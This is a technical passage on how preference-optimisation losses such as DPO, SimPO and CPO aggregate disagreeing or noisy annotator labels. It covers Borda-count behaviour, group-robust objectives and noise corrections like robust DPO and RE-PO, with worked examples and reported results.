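The third option helped with the two opposing personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly lowered accuracy on the other personality. Knowing each user's personality helped far more. In a second simulation, based on opinion polls from four countries, each user answered 32 questions with two options. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across the countries and a single DPO model averaged 73.0%, so finding the groups improved accuracy only slightly, even with many comparisons per user.

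Recording who gave each label may be a more practical first step than changing the question annotators are asked. Shirali and colleagues find that anonymous preferences cannot reveal the average reward across a mixed population, but even minimal information about the annotators can improve training.

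## What a single model learns from annotators who disagree

Most preference datasets pool their labels without recording who gave them, and training then fits one model to the pool. Even with unlimited data and no mistaken labels, that model may not learn what people want on average. To see what it does learn, assume that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, but that different groups have different rewards. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses to the same prompt:

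| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

### Why one Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the pool

In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between responses 1 and 3 is the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3, so two of the win rates determine the third. In the pooled labels, response 1 beats response 2 in 49.8% of comparisons, because group A nearly always prefers response 1 and group B almost never does. Response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits these two rates predicts that response 1 beats response 3 in 51.8%, but the actual rate is 57.5%.

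No three rewards can reproduce all three shares, since the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Training still finds the best-fitting rewards, which follow an old voting rule.

### The Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda counts. The proof is short in the form given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

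1. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each response's reward is zero.
2. For a response y, this means that the average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) over the sampled alternatives z equals the average share of annotators who prefer y to z.
3. The average share is the Borda count of y.
4. The average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

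The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward that training can adjust separately for each response. A neural network uses the same weights for every response, so it will follow the rule only approximately.

Shirali and colleagues point out that DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by Borda count, so the responses with the highest Borda counts gain the most probability relative to the reference model. A response with a low Borda count can still be the most likely one if the reference model gave it a much higher probability than the others.

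Borda count can also rank another response above one that wins every head-to-head vote. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. People always choose the response they value more. Response a has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60–40, but b has a higher Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57, because it beats c 90–10.

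Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win and would rank response *a* first. But it also makes every pair look unanimous, so the best reward gap becomes infinite. And when a dataset has only one label per pair, there is no majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses in general as implicit aggregation rules, which developers often adopt without examining them.

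### Why medium-length summaries win

Shirali and colleagues use summary length to show how Borda count can favour a middling response. Three equally large groups have these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

When annotators compare the medium summary with the long one, group A chooses the medium one with probability σ(−3) ≈ 0.047, and groups B and C each choose it with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, for an average of 0.503. By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the short one with probability 0.503, while the short and long summaries tie. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, although its average reward is the lowest.

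Group A's preference for long summaries is three times as strong as the other groups' preference for medium ones, but it has only about twice the effect on the vote. A reward gap of 1 moves a group's vote 23 points from an even split, and a gap of 3 moves it 45 points.

A single Bradley–Terry model fits these pooled labels exactly, unlike those in the first example, and gives the medium summary a reward 0.013 higher than the other two. A good fit to the labels is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the average reward.

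The same compression can let a majority's mild preference override a minority's strong one. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone gives one response a reward of 0.5. A second response gets 1 from 90% of people and −10 from the other 10%, who find it offensive. The second response wins 56% of comparisons, even though its average reward is only −0.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward agree when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. These examples violate that condition. In the summary example, everyone gives the medium summary the same reward, and people disagree only about the other two.

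Whether compression is harmful depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count gives annotators another reason to exaggerate. Someone who likes long summaries best and medium ones second can help the long ones by voting against medium ones whenever they appear.

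### How sampling changes the ranking

The Borda count depends on which alternatives annotators see. In the example with two groups, suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data and response 3 is rare. Response 2 narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparisons, but response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. Once response 3 makes up more than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, response 1 ranks above response 2. Collecting more labels would not prevent this change in order, which occurs even with unlimited data.

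This means the ranking depends on where the responses come from, as well as on what annotators prefer. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. If response 3 appeared in two wordings among 100 sampled responses, response 2 would rank first, but if it appeared in four, response 1 would, even though annotators' views of the three answers had not changed.

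Sampling matters only when the pool does not fit a single Bradley–Terry model. In the summary example, the medium summary leads by the same tiny margin no matter how often each length appears.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures are only a rough guide to language-model training, because the options were survey answers and the method assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. It therefore counts lasting disagreement within a group as noise.

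### Borda count without a reference model

The Borda proof requires only a loss of the form −log σ(difference in rewards), so it also covers the preference term of CPO. Ranking the labelled responses by likelihood then gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, because CPO has no reference model whose probabilities could change the order.

In the summary example with β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.013 makes the medium summary 1.14 times as likely as each of the others. If a reference model had made the long summary twice as likely as the medium one, DPO would reduce that ratio only to 1.76. Maximising average reward with a uniform reference would instead make the short and long summaries 28 times as likely as the medium one.

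CPO also has a fine-tuning term. On its own, this term makes each response's probability proportional to how often annotators choose it, which is its sampling frequency times its Borda count. If all responses are sampled equally often, the full CPO loss still ranks them by Borda count. Otherwise, a common response can become more likely than a rare one that wins a larger share of its comparisons.

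Because SimPO normalises reward by length, without a target margin it gives the response with the highest Borda count the highest average log-probability per token, but that response need not be the most likely. Suppose the short summary has 20 tokens and the medium one has 40. With β = 2, the reward gap of 0.013 is a difference of about 0.006 in average log-probability per token. If the medium summary averages −1.000 and the short one −1.006, their total log-probabilities are −40.0 and −20.1. The policy would produce this particular short summary about 400 million times as often as the medium one, even though the medium one has the higher reward.

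That ratio means that under SimPO, the voting rule does not directly determine which response the policy produces most often. Most of the model's summaries would not necessarily be short, because there are far more possible texts of 40 tokens than of 20.

### What a target margin does to a 70–30 vote

SimPO's target margin, m, changes how the model learns from a divided vote. Take one pair on which 70% of people prefer response a and 30% prefer response b, and let d be the reward of a minus that of b. Each label asks for its own chosen response to win by m, so the average loss is

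−0.7 log σ(d − m) − 0.3 log σ(−d − m).

Setting the slope to zero gives

0.7/0.3 = (1 + e^(d − m)) / (1 + e^(−d − m)).

Without a margin, the solution is d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, which the Bradley–Terry model correctly reads as a 70% majority. With m = 1, the solution is d ≈ 1.43, which it reads as 81%. The same calculation for other votes gives these majorities, in percent:

| Actual vote | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
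|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60–40 | 60 | 63 | 68 | 74 |
| 70–30 | 70 | 75 | 81 | 86 |
| 90–10 | 90 | 93 | 96 | 97 |

These figures are theoretical, not measured from a trained model. They assume many labels for one isolated pair, a reward gap that training can adjust freely, and training that reaches the minimum loss. Under those assumptions, a margin exaggerates every majority but does not change an even split.

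The Borda proof also doesn't hold exactly with a margin. Each comparison gets a weight that depends on the reward gap, and with m = 1, comparisons with the responses closest in reward count up to 1.46 times as much as comparisons with distant ones. The ranking can therefore differ slightly from the Borda ranking when several responses are nearly tied.

Meng and colleagues suggest that choosing the margin involves a trade-off of this kind, between representing the true rewards accurately and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, and they leave the question to future work. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) replaces the fixed margin with one that varies between pairs. This raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 54.3% to 55.4% with Llama-3-8B and from 29.3% to 31.2% with Mistral-7B. These win rates do not measure whether the varying margins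 represent divided votes any better than the fixed one.

Even without a margin, the policy does not answer in proportion to the vote. If both responses have 20 tokens and β = 2, a reward gap of 0.85 makes response a about 4,800 times as likely as response b. With a margin of m = 1, the ratio is about 1.6 million. Either way, the policy would almost never produce response b, which 30% of annotators prefer.

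### Average reward, the worst-off group or separate models

There are several views on what a single model should learn instead. One is to maximise the average reward over the population, and another is to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. Applied to the three examples from Shirali and colleagues, with equal sampling and the assumption that rewards are comparable between groups, the rules choose:

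| | Borda count | Average reward | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, three responses | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| Summary length | Medium | Short or long | Medium |
| Response that offends 10% | The offensive one | The alternative | The alternative |

The medium summary is a fair compromise if we judge each summary by its reward from the worst-off group, since it is the only one that no group gives a reward of 0. It looks mediocre under the other rule.

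Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward. Since comparisons can't determine the level of a group's rewards, a sensible rule should choose the same policy when all of one group's rewards shift by the same amount. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose group A gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and group B gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the rule picks the second. Adding 5 to both of group B's rewards changes these minimums to 3 and 1, so the rule picks the first.

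They prove that, if rewards can vary freely and the rule is continuous or monotone, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) passes the test. Their formal statement requires only the same ranking, which would also allow an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential. Requiring the same best policy under the KL penalty rules those functions out.

The argument has three premises that one can question:

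- **The level of each group's rewards is unknown.** This is true of comparisons, but ratings or an option to reject every response can supply a zero point. The worst-off group is then well defined, provided that the zero means the same thing to everyone.
- **The scale is known.** The Bradley–Terry model infers how much people care from how consistently they choose. Suppose group A prefers one response by 2 and group B prefers the other by 1, so the average favours group A's choice. If group B's labels were merely more careless and its true gap was 3, the average would favour group B's choice. If each group's scale is as unknown as its level, the same argument rules out the average too.
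- **The rule uses only the rewards of the response it is scoring.** As Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, Borda count passes the test but falls outside the proof, because it also uses the rewards of the alternatives. A rule based on each group's training loss escapes in the same way.

The proof also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights, but they accept that this is a social and political choice and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

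The average value of a response is also impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations choosing between a response worth 0 to everyone and another that half the people like and half dislike. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to those who like it and −1 to those who dislike it, an average of 1. In the other, those values are 1 and −3, an average of −1. If people always pick the response they value more, both populations vote 50–50.

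In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility this can lose. They define "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(b × difference in utility), where b sets how consistently people choose. If each person labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below about b/2. For b = 5, the bound is about 2.5, so for any method, some population gets less than half of the average utility it could have had.

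For large b, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about b even without a KL constraint, and with one it can grow exponentially with b. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the optimal distortion of b/2. It treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded when people prefer its response, and looks for a policy that no other can beat on average. The b/2 figure is a worst-case guarantee, so Nash learning may not improve on RLHF or DPO in every case. In the summary example, the medium summary wins both of its head-to-head votes, so unconstrained Nash learning would choose it every time. In the constrained version that Gölz and colleagues analyse, both policies must also stay close to a reference model.

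### Training for the worst-off group

The case for protecting the worst-off group is that an average can hide a serious loss to a few people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives an impossibility result for fitting a single reward to diverse preferences and proposes a max–min objective, which raises the lowest reward among the groups. This objective needs a zero point shared across groups, which preference comparisons don't provide.

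*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* avoids that problem by comparing losses, which depend only on differences between rewards. The algorithm gives each group a starting weight. It then repeatedly picks a group at random, draws a labelled pair from it, increases the group's weight according to the loss on that pair, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. After each rescaling, it updates the policy on that pair in proportion to the group's weight, so groups that the policy fits badly come to have more effect on training. The algorithm takes the loss as an input, so it could use a reference-free loss.

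A group's loss can also be high because its labels are noisy, even if the model is not neglecting it. If a group labels at random, its average loss cannot fall below 0.693, while a group that agrees 90% of the time can reach 0.325. Suppose the losses stay at these levels and the step size for the group weights is 0.1. After 100 draws from each group, the random group would have about 98% of the weight. Group-robust training therefore needs a way to distinguish a neglected group from a noisy one.

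*TPO* (2026) extends the idea to uncertainty about the labels and prompts as well as the group weights. For each pair, it lets the label probabilities differ from the observed ones and trains against the worst case. The optimal reward gap then stays finite, unlike in standard DPO.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a cautious approach that needs no group labels, judging each response by the bottom 1% of the scores their distributional model predicts for it. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They first had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. On 187 prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The cautious version of their best model did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on ordinary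 helpfulness comparisons was two points lower, at 66.2%. Without the caution, the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rather than from predicting a spread of scores.

Training a separate model for each group, as EM-DPO does, avoids choosing one compromise. However, EM-DPO recovered the groups poorly when each user made few choices. Separate models also require a way to tell which group a new user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

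### What annotator identities make possible

Knowing which labels came from the same person allows a partial correction toward the average reward. DPO in effect assumes that the average vote equals σ of the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of the approximation:

average vote ≈ σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) V,

where h is the average reward gap, V is its variance between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In training, DPO's implicit reward gap takes the place of h. For two equal groups with gaps of 2 and 0, the average gap is 1 and the vote is 69%. DPO infers a gap of 0.80 from that vote, while the corrected formula gives about 1.01.

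To estimate V, they train a model to predict the chance that one person gives a particular pair of answers. They use this to estimate how often the same person would choose the same response twice, then subtract the square of the average vote. The difference is a quarter of P, the measure of persistent disagreement, and dividing this difference by the squared slope of σ at h gives V. The training data need two labels from each person, but the labels can be on different pairs of responses. Using different pairs avoids people remembering their earlier answer, but the model then has to generalise to repeated questions, which it never saw in training.

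The approximation works best when disagreement is mild. If the two groups' gaps are 4 and −1, the true vote is 63%, but the formula gives 52%. In a simulation with three user types and 40 possible responses, DPO favoured the compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes helped further, which suggests the formula is only a rough guide when people disagree strongly.

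With a label from every user type on every pair, a loss can recover the average exactly. The trick is to keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one type prefers response a to response b are e raised to its reward gap. The odds that all types prefer a, given that they agree, are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps. If there are K equally common types, the loss on an agreed pair is therefore

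−log σ( K × implicit reward gap ),

and the loss on every other pair is zero.

In the summary example, all three groups prefer the long summary to the medium one with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269 ≈ 6.9%, and all three prefer the medium one with probability 2.5%. The long summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes, although it narrowly loses the ordinary vote. But only 9.4% of the votes are unanimous, and the training loss discards the rest.

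Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three types. Their theorem covers any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model, and that yields the best policy for the average reward given unlimited data. The proof considers cases where all but two types are certain of their choice. For the loss to have the right minimum whatever those two types prefer, its slope must be zero on every divided vote, so those votes cannot affect training. If each type chose at random, 12.5% of votes would be unanimous with four types, and only 0.2% with ten.

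They tested the agreement loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked in the same order as the average reward rose from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7%. For a separate reward model, it rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the simulation redrew the three users' labels for each pair until they agreed. Every pair therefore remained in the training data, so the experiment didn't test the main drawback of the agreement loss, which is that it discards pairs on which users disagree. For the long and medium summaries above, redrawing labels until the users agreed would take about 11 rounds, or 32 labels, on average.

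Shirali and colleagues suggest using the divided votes as well by training a separate reward model for each user type, averaging the models' scores, and relabelling the data with the averages. Any direct method, including a reference-free one, can then train on the new labels. This approach takes more computation and memory, and it works only if each user type has given enough labels to train its own reward model.

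## Correcting for mistaken labels and unreliable annotators

Some labels don't reflect what the annotator wanted. People click the wrong button, misread a response or guess. The usual description of such label noise is the random-flip model, in which every label starts out correct and is reversed with probability ε, the flip rate, which is below ½. If a share p of the correct labels favour response a, the expected share of recorded labels that do so is

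(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) p.

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, a unanimous vote becomes 80–20, a 70–30 vote becomes 62–38, and an even split stays even. Flips pull uneven votes toward the middle without changing which response has the majority. Borda counts shrink by the same formula, so a single model trained on unlimited labels would still rank the responses in the same order. Flips do harm by shrinking the reward gaps. They also do harm when training data is limited, because most pairs have only one label and a flipped label can't be distinguished from a correct one.

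### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Two corrections use a known flip rate, and they change the loss in opposite directions. Let d again be the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. Label smoothing is the soft-label loss with q = 1 − ε for every pair, so it trains on both orders of each pair:

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

With ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best gap for a pair that annotators always label the same way is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 instead of infinity.

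Label smoothing does not undo flipped labels. Suppose everyone prefers response a, but 20% of the labels are flipped, so the recorded vote is 80–20. DPO would learn an 80% preference for a. Label smoothing with a 20% flip rate would learn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, because it applies the flips a second time.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the second order a negative weight instead:

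[ −(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Over the flips, the weight on the correct order averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the weight on the wrong order averages 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The expected loss is therefore the DPO loss on clean labels, which is why the correction is called unbiased.

The negative weight has a cost. On a pair that is always labelled one way, the loss has no lower bound. It is about −3.3 at d = 10 and falls by another third for each further unit. The strength of the update shows the same difference between the methods:

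| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Update strength | At d = 0 | At d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−d) | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Label smoothing | σ(−d) − 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−d) + 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

When the gap between the two responses is already wide, label smoothing narrows it, while robust DPO keeps widening it at a third of full strength. If the label is flipped, robust DPO widens the gap in the wrong direction, and only correct labels on similar pairs can cancel the error. Most datasets have one label per pair, so nearly every pair would depend on similar pairs for this correction.

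Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features up to normalisation. If the starting model's responses cover those features well, the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of labels and is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). Reaching the same accuracy as at ε = 0 takes about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The proof assumes bounded parameters, which rules out the runaway gap.

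Robust DPO was tested by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. Only pairs with a clear winner were kept, and 40% of the labels were flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the classifier's average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. All these methods used a reference model. The injected noise matched the theory's assumptions exactly, with a constant flip rate and almost no real disagreement, so the conditions were ideal for the method.

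Both corrections depend only on d, so they also work with SimPO or the preference term of CPO. But in CPO and ORPO, the fine-tuning term also trains the model to imitate the worse response when a label is flipped, and correcting only the preference term does not fix this.

### When the minority is not mistaken

A correction for flips assumes that part of the minority vote is an error. Suppose 70% of people really prefer response a, 30% really prefer b, and nobody makes a mistake. With ε set to 0.2, robust DPO solves 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.7 and gets p = 0.83. It has "corrected" a true 70–30 split to 83–17. For other votes, the learned preferences would be, in percent:

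| Recorded vote | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60–40 | 60 | 56 | 67 |
| 70–30 | 70 | 62 | 83 |
| 80–20 | 80 | 68 | 100 |
| 90–10 | 90 | 74 | no minimum |

These figures assume many labels for one isolated pair. A minority of 20% or less disappears under robust DPO. Label smoothing, by contrast, makes the population look more divided than it is.

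We cannot tell from anonymous labels which of these treatments is right, because we cannot separate noise from stable differences between annotators. Choosing ε by performance on held-out data does not solve this problem if the held-out labels come from the same mixed population.

### Training on the flip model's own likelihood

A third option is to put the model's preference into the flip formula and maximise the probability of the recorded label. For a constant flip rate, this is what Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, do with their UDPO loss:

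−log( (eᵈ + a) / (eᵈ + 1) ), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

This differs from −log( (1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d) ) only by a constant. It never goes below zero, so it avoids robust DPO's unbounded loss, although an infinite gap still minimizes the loss on a pair that is always labelled one way. UDPO's update is also weaker than DPO's on pairs that the policy ranks against the label. At d = −5 and ε = 0.2, DPO's update strength is 0.99 and UDPO's is 0.02. A label that the policy strongly contradicts therefore has almost no effect on UDPO training, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the policy is wrong.

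Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise is harmless, because the best solution stays correct whenever the true flip rate is at or below the assumed one. But they assume that the true preference on every pair is unanimous, so overcorrecting still gives the right answer. If annotators really split 70–30 and no labels were flipped, assuming a flip rate of ε = 0.3 would turn that split into unanimity.

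They compared the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data, TL;DR and UltraFeedback, using the original labels, and on the first two also with extra injected flips. Every method had a reference model. These are the win rates on TL;DR against the SFT model, with Llama-3.2-3B as the policy and GPT-5 as the judge:

| Injected flips | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
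| IPO | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

The injected flips hurt robust DPO and UDPO much less than DPO, and the two performed about equally here. On UltraFeedback with its original labels, UDPO was about two points ahead of robust DPO. The 14-point lead over DPO with no injected flips is harder to interpret. Noise in TL;DR's own labels could explain it, but IPO had just as large a lead without correcting for flips, so the gain may have little to do with noise.

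### Flip rates that differ between pairs

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both responses are long. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same likelihood but estimates ε separately for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε with a logistic regression on the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the policy. If the estimated ε exceeds ½, the update trains the policy against the recorded label.

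Most of the tests injected noise. Xu and colleagues set up a random logistic model on features of this kind and flipped the pairs to which it gave the highest flip probabilities. FA-DPO then had to recover the pattern from length features alone. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, a Llama-3.1-8B policy ranked these shares of clean test pairs correctly:

| | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate against the SFT model |
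|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| SimPO | 57.1% | 39.0% |
| Robust DPO | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| FA-DPO | 78.9% | 68.5% |

FA-DPO uses a reference model, and SimPO was the only reference-free method in the comparison. SimPO's poor result shows that an uncorrected reference-free loss can perform much worse under systematic flips. FA-DPO's lead is less informative, because a logistic model produced the flips and FA-DPO fits the same kind of model to find them. With UltraFeedback's original labels and the smaller Pythia-1B, FA-DPO ranked more pairs correctly than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but their win rates were within 0.2 points of each other.

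Real disagreement can also depend on length. Zhang and colleagues found length to be the most common cause of diverging preferences, so a flip model based on length could misclassify a preference for short answers as a tendency to make errors.

### RE-PO and the reliability of each annotator

If a dataset records who gave each label, the model can use a separate flip rate for each annotator instead of each pair. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives annotator k a reliability ρₖ, the probability that their label is correct, so ρₖ = 1 − ε, where ε is that annotator's flip rate. Nobody observes which labels are correct, so RE-PO estimates reliability by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing which labels are correct and refitting the model to those guesses.

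1. **Expectation.** Let p be the policy's current probability that the labelled winner is better. The confidence that the label is correct follows from Bayes' rule: w = pρ / ( pρ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ) ).
2. **Maximisation, policy.** The policy trains on the soft label w, with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).
3. **Maximisation, annotator.** The new reliability is the average confidence in that annotator's labels. In practice, RE-PO moves the old value a tenth of the way toward the average in the current batch.

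Take an annotator with ρ = 0.9 and three labels in a batch:

| Policy's p | Confidence w | Update without RE-PO (1 − p) | Update with RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The average confidence is 0.66, so the reliability becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.66 ≈ 0.876. If the policy's probabilities stayed the same, the confidence in the third label would then fall from 0.32 to 0.27.

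For one pair in isolation, RE-PO discounts a suspicious label but does not reverse it, as long as the annotator is more reliable than a coin toss. The odds of the confidence w are the odds of p multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), so w always exceeds p and the update favours the labelled response. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a confidence near zero flips the direction of training. With a fixed reliability and the DPO loss, RE-PO's update w − p is identical to UDPO's.

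#### Which losses it can correct

To apply RE-PO to other losses, Cao and colleagues compute the loss for both orders of a pair and set

p = σ( loss with the labels swapped − loss with the labels as given ).

For DPO, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability. For SimPO, it corrects a flaw in the target margin by making the two winning probabilities add up to 1. The SimPO example pair, with d = −1 and m = 0.5, has p = 0.23.

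Applying the recipe to other losses can produce an objective that differs from the original, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. For IPO, the squared terms cancel and leave p = σ( 2 × (policy gap − reference gap)/β ), so training uses a logistic loss and no longer has IPO's finite target. For CPO, the fine-tuning term becomes part of the contrast, p = σ( (1 + β) × policy gap ), and no longer keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. Any gain over plain IPO or CPO therefore reflects both the noise correction and the change of loss.

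Reference-free versions also start with different confidence in each label. Under DPO, p starts at ½ for every pair, so every label starts with confidence ρ. Under CPO, p depends on raw log-likelihood from the first step. Suppose the labelled winner has a log-probability of −45 and the loser −40, perhaps only because the winner is longer. With β = 0.1, p = 0.004, and a label from an annotator with 90% reliability starts with a confidence of only 4%.

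#### Gains

The main experiments injected no noise. Their datasets used UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from the model being trained and labels from automatic reward models. RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, so it estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

| | Reference model | Mistral-7B: standard, smoothed, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard, smoothed, RE-PO |
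|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 28.5, 29.7, 35.5 | 40.8, 41.3, 44.1 |
| IPO | yes | 30.8, 29.7, 32.9 | 43.6, 40.3, 48.3 |
| SimPO | no | 28.3, 26.5, 30.4 | 44.5, 48.1, 46.9 |
| CPO | no | 26.3, 28.5, 27.6 | 35.9, 35.3, 40.1 |

RE-PO improved all eight results, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The two reference-free methods gained 1.3 to 4.2 points, but label smoothing did better in two of their four results. The largest gain, for DPO on Mistral-7B, depended on the initial reliability setting. The score was 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, but between 30.9% and 31.4% with values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55. Cao and colleagues used the best-scoring settings in their main results, so it is safer to expect a gain of two or three points.

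Models were also trained on MultiPref, where the noise is natural and 227 identified people gave the labels. RE-PO raised DPO's rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B. This test did not include a reference-free loss.

RE-PO rated most MultiPref annotators as highly reliable and discounted the labels of a smaller group. It is unclear whether that group was careless, because RE-PO measures how well an annotator agrees with a policy trained on everyone's labels, and someone with a consistent minority taste would also score badly. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the policy already matches the true preferences, but this assumes what training is supposed to achieve. In a test with injected noise that treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities.

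### Confusion matrices for annotators

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each possible truth. With three possible answers (A is better, tie, B is better), the matrix has nine entries. It can describe habits that a single reliability value per person cannot, such as favouring whichever response comes first or hardly ever committing to a preference. An annotator with the second habit has high probabilities in the tie column.

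RGPO runs EM on the labels before any language-model training, so its estimates do not depend on the policy. It computes the probability of each possible true label from all the annotators' answers, re-estimates the matrices and the overall frequency of each true label, and repeats.

Suppose two weak annotators say A and a strong one says B. Whatever the truth is, the weak annotators report it with probability 0.4 and give each wrong answer with probability 0.3. For the strong annotator the figures are 0.8 and 0.1. If A and B are each the truth on 40% of pairs and ties on 20%, the three possibilities have these weights:

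- A: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0064
- Tie: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0018
- B: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0288

B has 78% of the total, so RGPO makes it the chosen response even though A won the vote 2–1. RGPO removes a pair from the training data if its most likely true label is a tie.

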